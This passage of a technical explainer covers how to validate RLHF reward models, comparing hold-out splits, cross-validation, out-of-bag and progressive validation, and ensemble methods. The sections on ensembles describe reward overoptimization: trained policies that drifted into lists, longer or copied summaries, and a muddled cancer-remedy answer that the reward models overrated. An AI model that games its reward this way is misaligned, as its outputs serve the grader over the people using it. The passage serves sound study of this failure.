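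The Atari experiments were at the other extreme. At the speeds the two papers report, Christiano and colleagues' predictors processed each label about 900 times on average, and Ibarz and colleagues' model processed each training label more than 11,000 times. These networks were trained from scratch and would have learned very little from one pass over a few thousand clips, but repeating the labels so often made strong regularization necessary.

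A single pass also provides a substitute for a validation curve. The developer can record the loss and accuracy on each batch just before the model trains on it, when those pairs are still new to the model. In a pass over 50,000 comparisons, the last 2,000 measure accuracy to within about 2 points without removing any label from training. The estimate describes the model shortly before training ends. It also requires a random order and no overlap between these last pairs and earlier ones. A team can prevent overlap by putting all the comparisons from some prompts at the end.

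One pass over a dataset can include several passes over the same judgement. Merged public datasets may contain duplicates. Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in their training data, so one pass covered each label four times. Knox and colleagues doubled their data by adding a reversed copy of every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted within one pass when the pairs were shuffled and each answer appeared in several of them.

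A single pass can also be too little training. With batches of 64, one pass over 50,000 comparisons gives the model about 780 updates, but one pass over 560 gives it nine. A team with a small pool may need several passes, a higher learning rate or smaller batches, and it can't learn which from the experience of large projects.

### Stopping when the training loss settles

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, propose using the training loss to decide how long to train the reward model. Their method, LEOPARD, learns from comparisons and from demonstrations of good or bad behaviour. They argue that these sources need different amounts of training. Demonstrations usually look very different from the policy's behaviour, so the model learns to tell the two apart within a few passes and may then overfit. Comparisons between clips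 of the policy's behaviour are harder to learn. Because the mix of comparisons and demonstrations changes from round to round, they see no sense in fixing the number of training steps in advance.

Their rule stops training once the loss changes by less than 10% for three steps in a row. For example, if the loss goes 0.69, 0.60, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, the last three changes are 8%, 6% and 4%, so training stops. Training is also limited to 256 passes over the smallest data source, but it rarely reaches that limit.

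The rule cannot detect overfitting, because the training loss can settle before or after the validation loss starts to rise. It is also sensitive to settings unrelated to overfitting. With a low learning rate, the loss may fall by only 5% per step from the beginning, and training would stop almost immediately. With small batches of 32 new comparisons per step, chance alone typically changes the measured loss by nearly 20%, so training could continue long after the model had learned what it could. Averaging the loss over many batches can reduce this problem.

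Brown and colleagues compared their rule with fixed numbers of passes for AILP, an older method that also learns from comparisons and demonstrations, but not for LEOPARD. The table shows the true reward the policies earned in four simulated tasks, averaged over 16 runs with synthetic feedback. Higher numbers are better.

| Reward model training in each round | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
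|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | 3 | −249 | −684 | −1,130 |
| 1 pass | 14 | −266 | −2,010 | −237 |
| 2 passes | 25 | −172 | −2,270 | −300 |
| 4 passes | −129 | −181 | −1,930 | 150 |
| 8 passes | −87 | −180 | −813 | 148 |

The rule had the best average in Lunar Lander and by far the worst in Ant. In the other two tasks, the differences were mostly within the margin of error. These results don't support using the rule instead of a fixed number of passes, and the rule can't account for LEOPARD's much higher scores on all four tasks.

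These results do count against always using one pass. In Lunar Lander and Ant, eight passes per round did better than one. But when the team trained AILP on demonstrations alone, one pass beat eight in Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander and Ant. This fits the argument that comparisons need more training than demonstrations. However, there were eight rounds, so even "one pass" could use the earliest data eight times. AILP also performed poorly throughout, and policy scores don't show whether the reward model was overfitting. For language models, the evidence still favours few passes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, four passes over the same labels brought no benefit.

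### Very simple reward models

Knox and colleagues also trained without a validation set, but they had a better reason, which was that their reward function was linear. It added up six features of the van's situation, such as hitting a roadblock or reaching the destination, each multiplied by a learned weight. With their own preference model, the training loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the weights from the pass with the lowest training loss. They found no evidence of overfitting.

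A standard statistical approximation, the basis of the Akaike information criterion, explains why. For a simple model with k adjustable parameters and n training labels, the expected loss on new data exceeds the training loss by about k/n. With six weights and 1,812 comparisons, the gap is about 0.003, too small to matter. With 18 comparisons, the size of the smallest human preference sets the team tested, it is about 0.33. The approximation is rough at that size, but the training loss would clearly be a poor guide to the loss on new data.

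Most reward models are far outside the safe range. The small networks that Christiano and colleagues used for robotics each had 4,096 weights between their two hidden layers alone and were trained on about 440 distinct labels. The formula does not apply to such networks, but they clearly have enough parameters to memorise their labels. Knox and colleagues themselves advise that training for a more complex reward function should probably be stopped based on validation loss, and they suggest withholding some preferences to guard against overfitting.

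They also chose the learning rate and the number of passes using synthetic comparisons, which needed no human labeling but were generated from the true reward function, which most developers don't have. A developer who can write down the true reward for a similar, simpler task could tune these settings the same way, but would still have to hope that they work on the real task.

### When a fixed recipe needs a check

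A fixed recipe is reasonably safe when the new project closely resembles the one that produced it. A team that retrains the same language model every month, on a similar number of comparisons from the same annotators, can reuse last month's learning rate and again train for a single pass over the data. If the team records the loss on each batch before training on that batch, it will also notice when the new data is much harder to predict. A fixed recipe is also safe for a linear reward function with hundreds of labels per weight.

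The recipe needs a check after a change of base model, a large change in the number of labels, or a move to noisier annotators or AI labels. It also needs one whenever the model makes several passes over the data, because the loss on repeated labels is no longer a fair test. If accuracy rises by 1.1 points per doubling of the data, as Stiennon and colleagues found, holding out 1,000 of 50,000 comparisons lowers it by only about 0.03 points. Holding out 130 of 700 might lower it by nearly a point if each doubling is worth 3 points. In both cases the team can use the split to choose the number of passes and the strength of the penalty, then retrain on every label with those settings.

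A stopping point is harder to carry over to the final run than a fixed penalty, because the larger training set may need a different number of updates. Keeping the same number of passes is a reasonable starting point. If another half pass would have raised the validation loss sharply, the team should keep the model it has already validated, since the gain from the extra labels is probably smaller than the risk of overfitting.

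### How repeated tuning wears out a split

A validation score overstates the quality of a model chosen for that score, and the overstatement grows as the developer tries more changes on the same pairs. The table shows the apparent gain from luck if a developer tried many equally good variants of a reward model and kept the highest scorer. It assumes each variant differs from the original on 10% of pairs, with independent errors.

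| Variants tried | 200 validation labels | 1,000 labels | 8,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |

Building each change on the last can overfit the validation split faster than testing changes separately. Suppose a developer with 200 validation labels makes ten small changes in turn. Each alters 2% of the rankings without making the model better or worse overall, and the developer keeps only the changes that raise the validation score. Each attempt adds about 0.4 points on average, so the score rises by about 4 points. Trying the same ten changes separately and keeping only the best would add about 1.5 points.

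How often a developer consults the validation split matters less than how many different models the results could lead to. Ibarz and colleagues' rule could use the validation loss at each of about three million learning steps, but it only moved one coefficient up or down, so it had little opportunity to fit the quirks of individual labels. Early stopping is also fairly safe, because successive checkpoints of a model rank nearly all pairs the same way. Choosing among different architectures, data filters and labelling instructions overfits the split much faster.

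A team can slow overfitting to the validation split by adopting a change only if it beats the current model by about two standard errors, and by recording how many variants it has tried. When new comparisons arrive, the team can draw a fresh random validation split from them and move the old one into training, so that the model eventually trains on every label. The team then has to rescore the current model on the new split, because using its old score would give it an unfair advantage over later candidates.

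## Validating on labels that are also used for training

A label only has to be new to the model it tests, so a comparison that trained one reward model can still fairly test another. This is why a team can move an old validation split into training once new comparisons arrive. Four procedures rely on this to use the same labels for both training and testing. They usually require extra training runs, and the score often comes from a slightly different model than the one the developer will use.

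### Out-of-bag validation

Out-of-bag validation suits a developer who is training an ensemble, meaning several reward models for the same task whose scores the developer averages. Each member trains on its own bootstrap sample, which the developer builds by drawing a comparison at random from the pool, putting it back, and repeating until the sample is as large as the pool. Some comparisons are drawn several times and others never are. The developer tests each member on the comparisons missing from its sample, which are called its out-of-bag labels.

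In a pool of n comparisons, a single draw misses a particular one with probability 1 − 1/n. The chance that all n draws miss it is

(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

because the logarithm of 1 − 1/n is close to −1/n when n is large, and n draws multiply it to about −1. *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* (2013) describes the missed points as a way to avoid a separate hold-out set. Their number varies from sample to sample, but not by much. With 700 comparisons, each member has about 258 out-of-bag labels, give or take 8.

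Christiano and colleagues probably used out-of-bag validation. They trained each reward predictor on a sample drawn with replacement and as large as the whole database, and they held out a fraction 1/e of the data for each predictor. Such a sample leaves out about 1/e of the labels on average, but the paper doesn't connect the two steps, so this reading is an inference from the matching fraction. If they had instead set aside 1/e of the labels first and drawn the samples from the rest, each predictor would have trained on only about 350 distinct comparisons out of 700, not 440.

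With three predictors, the chance that a label is missing from all three samples is 0.37³, or 5%, so about 95% of the labels train at least one predictor. The chance that a label is in all three samples is 0.63³, or 25%, so about 75% of the labels can test at least one.

For each label, the developer averages the predictions of the ensemble members that did not train on it and checks whether the average ranks the human's choice higher. With three members, 44% of the labels can be used to test only one member, and 26% can be used to test two. The resulting out-of-bag score therefore mostly measures the accuracy of single members and pairs, while the policy trains on the average of all three. Averaging usually helps, so the score probably understates the ensemble's accuracy. Only the 5% of labels that no member trained on can be used to test the whole ensemble. Out of 700 labels, that is 35,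 which gives a margin of error of about 15 points.

The test takes no extra training runs if the developer wants an ensemble anyway. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) counts M training runs for M members, compared with K × M for K-fold cross-validation. It also warns that bootstrap samples can lower accuracy and that ensembles usually do better without them. If each doubling of the data adds 3 points of accuracy, training each reward model on 63% of the labels lowers its accuracy by 2 points, though averaging the models may recover some of that loss.

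Most of the experience with out-of-bag scores comes from other kinds of model. According to *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), these scores approximate the true test error well in many cases, especially for ensembles of decision trees. Repeats in a bootstrap sample may harm the training of a large neural network. About 26% of the comparisons appear at least twice, so one pass over the sample trains on those labels more than once. A team that relies on single-pass training can delete the repeats without changing the out-of-bag labels.

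To keep the test fair, the developer should sample whole prompts rather than individual pairs if prompts have several pairs each. If labels keep arriving during training, the developer should also choose which members will train on each label once, when it arrives. Redrawing the samples later could result in testing a member on a label it has already trained on.

### K-fold cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the developer uses every label to test a model that wasn't trained on it. A developer with 1,000 comparisons shuffles them and divides them into five folds of 200. The developer trains the first model on folds two to five and tests it on fold one, then trains the second on every fold except fold two and tests it on fold two, and so on. If the five accuracies are 66%, 71%, 69%, 73% and 66%, the cross-validated accuracy is their average, 69%. The spread between folds isn't a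 concern, since chance alone typically moves an accuracy measured on 200 labels by about 3 points.

Each of these models trained on 800 labels, so 69% is slightly below what the same recipe would achieve with all 1,000. If accuracy rises 3 points with each doubling of the labels, the shortfall is about one point. Ten folds would reduce it to half a point but take twice as many runs. Comparing four settings with five folds takes 20 runs, plus one to train the final model.

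Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, proved that the k-fold estimate is more accurate than a single hold-out of one fold when there are more than two folds and more than one label in each. The proof assumes that the order of the training examples doesn't matter, which a developer can arrange by shuffling them. But the theorem doesn't establish how much more accurate the estimate is. The worst-case guarantee for five folds of 200 labels is the same as for a single hold-out of 200.

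A known example shows why a thousand tests can give much less information than a thousand independent ones. A learner ignores its inputs and predicts "yes" if it saw an even number of "yes" labels in training, and "no" otherwise. On balanced data it is right half the time. Suppose it is tested by leaving out one label at a time. If the whole dataset has an even number of "yes" labels, removing a "yes" makes the learner predict "no", and removing a "no" makes it predict "yes", so it fails every test. If the number is odd, it passes every test. The estimate is therefore always wrong by 50 percentage points, however many labels there are. No sensible reward model behaves like this, but the models in cross-validation share most of their training data, so their errors are related.

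### What the cross-validated score describes

The example's 69% comes from five models, and the developer will normally use a sixth, trained on all 1,000 labels. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked whether such a score estimates the accuracy of the particular model trained on the developer's data or the average accuracy of all the models the same procedure would produce from fresh datasets of the same size. They proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average more precisely than the particular model's accuracy.

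Suppose two teams collect different answers for the same inputs and each fits a linear regression. The first team's cross-validation score provably predicts the error of the first team's model no better than the second team's score does. Bradley-Terry training amounts to logistic regression when the reward function is linear, and in simulations of logistic regression the score did track the particular model's error, but only weakly. No such proof exists for neural networks, but a cross-validated score can't reveal that the final training run had an unlucky random starting point, because that run took no part in the test.

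This makes cross-validation better suited to choosing a training recipe than to certifying a finished model. Bates and colleagues also cite work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of one. When comparing two recipes, the developer should use the same folds for both.

The error bars need more care. The usual formula treats the 1,000 results as independent, but each label tests one model and helps to train the other four. For n labels in folds of m, the variance of the average is

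[a₁ + (m − 1)a₂ + (n − m)a₃] / n,

where a₁ is the variance of one result, a₂ the covariance of two results from the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two results from different folds. The usual formula keeps only a₁. The covariances are typically positive, and although each is tiny, there are a great many of them. If any two results in the five-fold example have a correlation of just 0.001, the variance doubles and the 95% margin grows from 2.9 points to 4.1.

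Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult case with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. With ordinary linear regression on 20 features, the intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 400 observations.

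No formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single cross-validation run. The team's solution, nested cross-validation, sets aside one fold, cross-validates on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the fold it set aside. Repeating this many times shows how far off cross-validation estimates typically are. One round with ten folds takes 100 training runs, and the team used 200 random splits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) looks for ways to reduce this computation, but for regression models, which are far simpler than a neural reward model.

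In the simulations with 50 to 200 observations, nested cross-validation produced intervals 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the usual ones. The same factors would put the margin in the five-fold example between 3.5 and 5.4 points, still smaller than the 6.4 points from a single split of 200. However, nobody has measured the factor for neural reward models.

Repeating random splits of the same labels can't remove the problem either. Afendras and Markatou give the variance of the average over J random splits as

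(V − C)/J + C,

where V is the variance of one split's result and C the covariance between two splits. More splits shrink only the first term. If the correlation between splits is 0.3 and each tests 200 of the 1,000 labels, the standard error falls from 3.2 points with one split to 2.1 with five, and can never fall below 1.8.

### Choosing on a split, then retraining on everything

Choosing the settings on a single validation split and then retraining on all the labels takes less compute, because it adds only one run however many candidates there were. Ding and colleagues describe retraining on the complete data as the normal last step of cross-validation too.

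The retrained model has no test score of its own. Its training data now includes the old validation labels, so high accuracy on them doesn't show how well it predicts new labels. The developer is assuming that training on more labels of the same kind, with the same settings, will produce a model at least as good as the one tested before retraining.

A model retrained on all the data, including the held-out part, usually does at least as well on average as the held-out test indicated. Bates and colleagues simulated this with 100 observations and 20 features, training on 80 observations and testing on 20. The measured error averaged 33.3%, while models retrained on all 100 observations had a true error of 28.7%. The 90% intervals missed the true error 20% of the time instead of 10%, mostly because they were too high. Bates and colleagues don't consider the extra uncertainty from retraining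 a practical concern.

Retraining with the extra labels can still produce a worse model by chance. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varies by about 0.5 points from run to run because of the random starting point. If the extra labels add one point on average, the retrained model has an 8% chance of being worse than the validated one. If the pool is so large that a fifth of the labels adds only 0.35 points, the chance is 31%. A team with a large pool may reasonably keep the model it has measured.

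Retraining is riskier when the best settings depend on the amount of data. Ding and colleagues show this with simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten. They fitted models that used between one and 15 previous values. With 2,000 or 3,000 observations, the ten-value model predicted best. With 100 or 500, it did not, because estimating so many parameters from so little data added more error than using the extra values removed. A developer who tunes on half of a small pool could likewise choose a network or a penalty that is wrong for the full pool. Going from 80% of the labels to 100% changes the amount of data much less than going from half to all of them.

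The developer can measure how the best stopping point changes with the number of training labels. Suppose the validation loss was lowest after four passes over 800 labels, which is 100 updates in batches of 32. With 1,000 labels, 100 updates make only 3.2 passes, and four passes take 125 updates. To choose between them, the developer can repeat the validation with 200 and 400 training labels. If the best number of passes falls from six with 200 labels to five with 400 and four with 800, four or slightly fewer is a sensible choice for 1,000.

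A developer can also check the retrained model by comparing its rankings of unlabelled pairs with the validated model's. If the two models rank 8% of pairs differently, their accuracies can differ by at most 8 points. Fresh human labels on 100 of those pairs then measure the change in accuracy to within about 1.6 points. This is a cheap way to catch a failed run, but the estimate of the retrained model's accuracy inherits any error in the original validation score.

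### Testing each batch before training on it

Progressive validation means testing the current reward model on each new batch of labels before training on that batch. Recording the loss on each batch during a single pass over the data does the same within one training run.

Suppose comparisons arrive in ten batches of 500. The first batch goes straight into training because there is no trained model to test yet. Each later batch is used to test the model trained on all the earlier batches, and is then added to the training data. The second batch therefore tests a model trained on 500 labels, and the tenth tests one trained on 4,500. All 5,000 labels end up in training and 4,500 of them also serve as test labels, but the final model has not been tested.

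Blum and colleagues introduced the method and proved that its estimate is as reliable as one from an ordinary hold-out set of the same size. Each label is used to test a model that was not trained on it, though it may help train every later model. The errors in the test results are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. This makes the usual formula for the margin of error safe to use here, unlike in cross-validation.

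However, the guarantee applies to the average accuracy of all the models trained along the way, most of which were weaker than the last one. The table assumes that the first model is right on 60% of pairs and that each doubling of the labels adds 3 points, so the final model would be right on 70%.

| Batches in the average | Test labels | Expected score | Shortfall from the final model | 95% margin |
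|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4,500 | 66.2% | 3.8 points | ±1.4 points |
| Last five | 2,500 | 68.3% | 1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Last three | 1,500 | 69.0% | 1.0 point | ±2.3 points |
| Last one | 500 | 69.5% | 0.5 points | ±4.0 points |

Averaging the last three batches is a reasonable compromise. Plotting all nine results against the number of training labels would use more of the data, and the developer could then extend the curve to 5,000 labels.

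Blum and colleagues tested progressive validation on an artificial task in which one of many yes-or-no features determined the answer. With 15 examples, it gave a more accurate model and a better estimate of its accuracy than a conventional split did with 19. But the task favoured the method, because a few extra training examples were unusually valuable. The learner was barely better than guessing until it had seen enough examples to rule out almost every wrong feature, and then it improved abruptly.

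The proof also assumes that the examples come from one fixed source. In reinforcement learning the policy changes between batches, so the tenth batch may contain harder pairs than the second. Each score is still a fair test of the reward model on the outputs of its own period, but the average mixes changes in the reward model with changes in the policy. If the score stays at 66%, the reward model could have stopped learning, or it could have improved just enough to offset the harder pairs. Christiano and colleagues adapted to the changing policy in their Atari runs by training only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels kept enough weight. For the same reason, recent batches are better evidence about the current reward model than old ones.

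Progressive validation adds almost no computation if the team updates one network continuously. Retraining from scratch after every batch takes more. Over ten batches of 500 labels, the models would train on 27,500 labels in total, counting repeats, or 5.5 times as many as a single model trained once at the end.

### Extra training runs against the price of labels

The table compares the procedures for a pool of 1,000 comparisons and one choice of settings. The run counts include the final model.

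| Procedure | Training runs | Labels used in training | Labels used for testing | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag, three members | 3 | about 950 | about 750 | mostly single members and pairs |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | models trained on 800 labels |
| Split of 200, then retraining | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | one model trained on 800 labels |
| Progressive, ten batches of 100 | 10, or 1 continuous run | 1,000 | 900 | models trained on 100 to 900 labels |

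For a small network, the choice between buying a test set and cross-validating depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost $25, which paid for about a day on a machine with one GPU and included training the policy. At their labelling costs, 1,000 more comparisons cost about $7, so buying a test set was cheaper than repeating the whole run. But cross-validating the reward model doesn't require a new policy. The developer can save the comparisons and refit only the reward network, which had just two layers of 64 units in the robotics tasks. If each label costs $1, as Lambert estimates for language-model data, 200 test labels cost as much as eight complete Atari runs, and refitting a small network a few more times is clearly cheaper.

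A rough calculation suggests that computing is cheaper than labels even for a large language model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. If a comparison contains 1,000 tokens in total, one pass over 50,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 15 hours on one modern AI chip, or about $45 at $3 an hour. The five test runs of cross-validation would cost about $175, since each uses 80% of the labels. A test set of 2,000 labels costs $2,000 at $1 each. The real computing bill will be higher, because a model of this size needs several chips at once and engineers have to manage the runs, but even ten times the estimate would be less than the price of the labels.

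The better argument against cross-validation in a large project is that it improves accuracy very little. At 1.1 points per doubling of the training labels, holding out 2,000 of 50,000 labels lowers accuracy by about 0.06 points. Avoiding that loss is hardly worth five more training runs and an uncertain margin of error, when a simple split tests the model the team will use.

With only 1,000 labels, cross-validation is worth considering even for a large language model. One pass over so few comparisons takes minutes, and the developer can test on all 1,000 without buying another 800. If the developer also needs to certify the finished model, it must set aside some labels that are not used for training or tuning.

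## Ensemble disagreement as a warning without new labels

Every validation method described so far needs a human label for each pair it tests. A developer who has trained several reward models for the same task can also compare their scores, which needs no new labels. This works on any output, including one the policy has just written.

The labels determine some scores much better than others. If thousands of comparisons show that people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, every member of the ensemble will learn this, whatever its starting point. But if no comparison involves Latin poems, a Latin poem's score depends on random details of each member's training, and the members will probably differ. A wide spread in the members' scores for an output therefore suggests that the labels do little to determine its score.

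### Computing the spread and a cautious score

For k members that give an output the scores r₁ to r_k, the mean and variance are

m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

v = [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²] / k,

and the spread is the standard deviation, √v. The developer can simply monitor the spread, or lower the score of any output on which the members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such cautious scores. One is the minimum, the lowest score from any member. The other is m − λv, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

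The table shows three invented answers to the same question, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Three members' scores | Mean | Spread | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off topic | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.99 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Long and evasive | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

One member overrates the off-topic answer by enough to raise its mean score above the correct answer's. Both cautious scores fix this, but they don't help with the long, evasive answer, because all three members overrate it by about the same amount.

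The members' scores need a common zero point before the developer can compare them. Because training fixes only the differences between scores, one member might score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the ensemble would be no better than a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two answers' scores to the training loss, which pulls the sum towards zero. Christiano and colleagues normalised each predictor separately before averaging. A developer can also calculate the difference between two answers' scores for each member, which cancels any constant offset, and then measure the spread of those differences across members.

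Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one ensemble may penalize disagreement too heavily in another. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well in their experiments.

### How far ensembles reduced overoptimization

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

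In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. Neither cautious score led to overoptimization. Using the plain mean did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels, since one member's large error can still raise the average.

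In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from its original outputs, as measured by KL divergence. With noisy labels and a cautious score, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance. Ensembles of four or five members worked clearly better than ensembles of three.

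Part of this benefit may come from offsetting overfitting in the individual reward models. The team trained each one for five passes over the data, whereas language model developers often stop after one. An ensemble averages out some of what each model has memorised, so a team that used a validation split to stop training earlier might gain less from ensembling.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks. They also varied the pretraining behind their reward models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, with different starting values and different samples of the same text collection. They then trained five reward models from each version, for a total of 25 per task and size.

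The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. Among the largest models for judging Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of those models each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they came from the same pretrained version, and 26% if they came from different versions. Held-out accuracy did not reveal these large differences in how the models would influence a policy.

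The team compared ensembles of five models with single models. They selected an answer from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, using the mean score of each ensemble. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the original policy.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five from one pretrained version | Five from different versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
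| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining helped more in every row. Reward models built from the same pretrained model start with the same internal representation of text, so they tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. Separate pretraining varies that representation too, but it is so expensive that most developers can afford to repeat only the last stage of training.

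A team that can move to a larger base model should probably do that before it builds an ensemble, unless it wants the spread in scores for monitoring. A single model of 3 billion parameters takes less computation to run than an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, and it did slightly better on summaries but 1.3 points worse on assistant replies. One 770-million-parameter model beat an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks.

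Reinforcement learning optimized harder against the reward models. For summaries and 770-million-parameter reward models, the team weakened the penalty for moving away from the original policy from 0.03 to 0.01. The quality score then fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with an ensemble of five from the same pretrained version. It rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with five from different pretrained versions, so optimizing against that ensemble still improved the summaries at a distance from the original policy where the other two setups made them worse.

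The two teams disagree about cautious scores. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the plain mean usually did at least as well as any cautious score. The results may differ because the policies in those experiments chose among at most 64 answers, while Coste and colleagues allowed 12,500. A search that wide is far more likely to find an output that one faulty ensemble member scores much too high. A cautious score is sensible when the labels are noisy or the optimisation is heavy.

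These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the main model of Liu and colleagues in 2025. Coste and colleagues also collected all their labels before policy training began and leave open whether ensembles help as much when people keep labelling new outputs.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the trained policies had drifted far from both the original policy and the human-labelled data. In each case, the whole ensemble rewarded the change.

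- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the labelled data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much more from the post. The longest stretch of text they shared with it also doubled.
- News summaries became very short when the reward model scored factual accuracy.
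- Those news summaries also left out most specific details, such as numbers.

The team's explanation is that an ensemble measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimates it far from the training data. If all five members learn that longer summaries are better, they will all overrate extremely long ones, and their scores will differ little.

A random validation split might not have caught these faults either. Lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected replies, so a reward model's preference for lists may not have lowered its accuracy on held-out pairs much. The team found the problem by counting, and a program can do this without new labels by tracking the average length, the share of lists and the amount of copied text as the policy trains, and comparing them with the labelled data. This comparison can show when to ask people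 whether they dislike a change, though it can't replace their judgement.

### Five models that agreed and were often wrong

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a simple test of whether agreement indicates accuracy. They trained five reward models from GPT-2, a small language model, each on a random 90% of the HH-RLHF training pairs. The ensemble ranked the human's choice higher on 66% of the 8,552 test pairs, though the standard deviation of the five models' predicted probabilities averaged only 0.039.

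With the spread read as a margin of error, the predictions look accurate to within about four percentage points, yet a third of the rankings were scored as wrong. Wrong test labels account for part of this. If 10% to 25% of the labels are wrong at random, an ensemble that scores 66% actually misranks 18% to 30% of pairs, rather than 34%.

The members may also have all predicted that many pairs were close. If all five give answer A a 60% chance of winning, the spread is near zero, but A will still lose about 40% of such pairs if that estimate is accurate. The spread measures only how much predictions vary between members. It doesn't measure the unpredictability of human choice or any mistake that all the members learned from their common data. These five started from the same pretrained network, and any two of them shared about 90% of their training pairs.

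An example from the paper shows how a shared mistake can badly mislead an ensemble. One prompt asked which herbs cure cancer. The reply the human labeller preferred warned against using herbs, and the ensemble gave it a score of 0.65, with a spread of 0.25. One of the trained policies answered with a muddled list of supposed remedies that included "Lampshade", and the ensemble gave it 3.13, with a spread of 0.27. Subtracting the spread would lower both scores by nearly the same amount, so the muddled list would still score much higher.

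### Choosing which pairs to label

Disagreement might still help decide which pairs to label next. If the members already agree on a pair, its label will probably teach them little. But both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing pairs at random worked as well or better in some or all of their tests.

Christiano and colleagues made the comparison with error-free synthetic labels, so careless labelling of difficult pairs can't explain their result. One likely cause is that they used only three predictors. A variance calculated from k roughly normal scores has a random error of about √(2/(k − 1)) times its true value, which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 47% for ten. When a team picks the top tenth of pairs by such a rough measure, many are selected by chance. The pairs with truly high variance may be unusual moments from which the reward model learns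 little about ordinary behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation. They would prefer to choose pairs by the expected value of information, which is how much knowing the label is expected to improve the result. The predictors can disagree about a pair whose label is worthless by this standard, for example because the pair shows a situation the policy will never encounter again. Pairs that the reward models disagree on may also be hard for human labellers to judge.

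A team that wants to try disagreement-based selection should also label a random batch of the same size, train a reward model on each batch, and compare the two models on a random held-out set. Without that set, the team could not tell whether the selection was helping.

### Finding doubtful labels

Ensembles have been more successful at checking labels that a developer already has. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation across the ten models of the score difference that Xu and colleagues used to find labelling mistakes. The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the response that the human had rejected higher, even though they had been trained on the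 human's label.

To check whether such labels were wrong, the team sorted the validation pairs by the mean difference and had GPT-4 judge them in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54% of those with a mean near zero and 96% of those in the highest group.

They also trained separate reward models on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. When the team reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, models trained on them improved considerably.

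The useful signal here was the mean, and the spread would have pointed to the wrong pairs. The paper gives three examples.

| Pair | Mean difference | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller preferred "That's a tough one" to detailed advice on studying | −5.86 | 0.75 |
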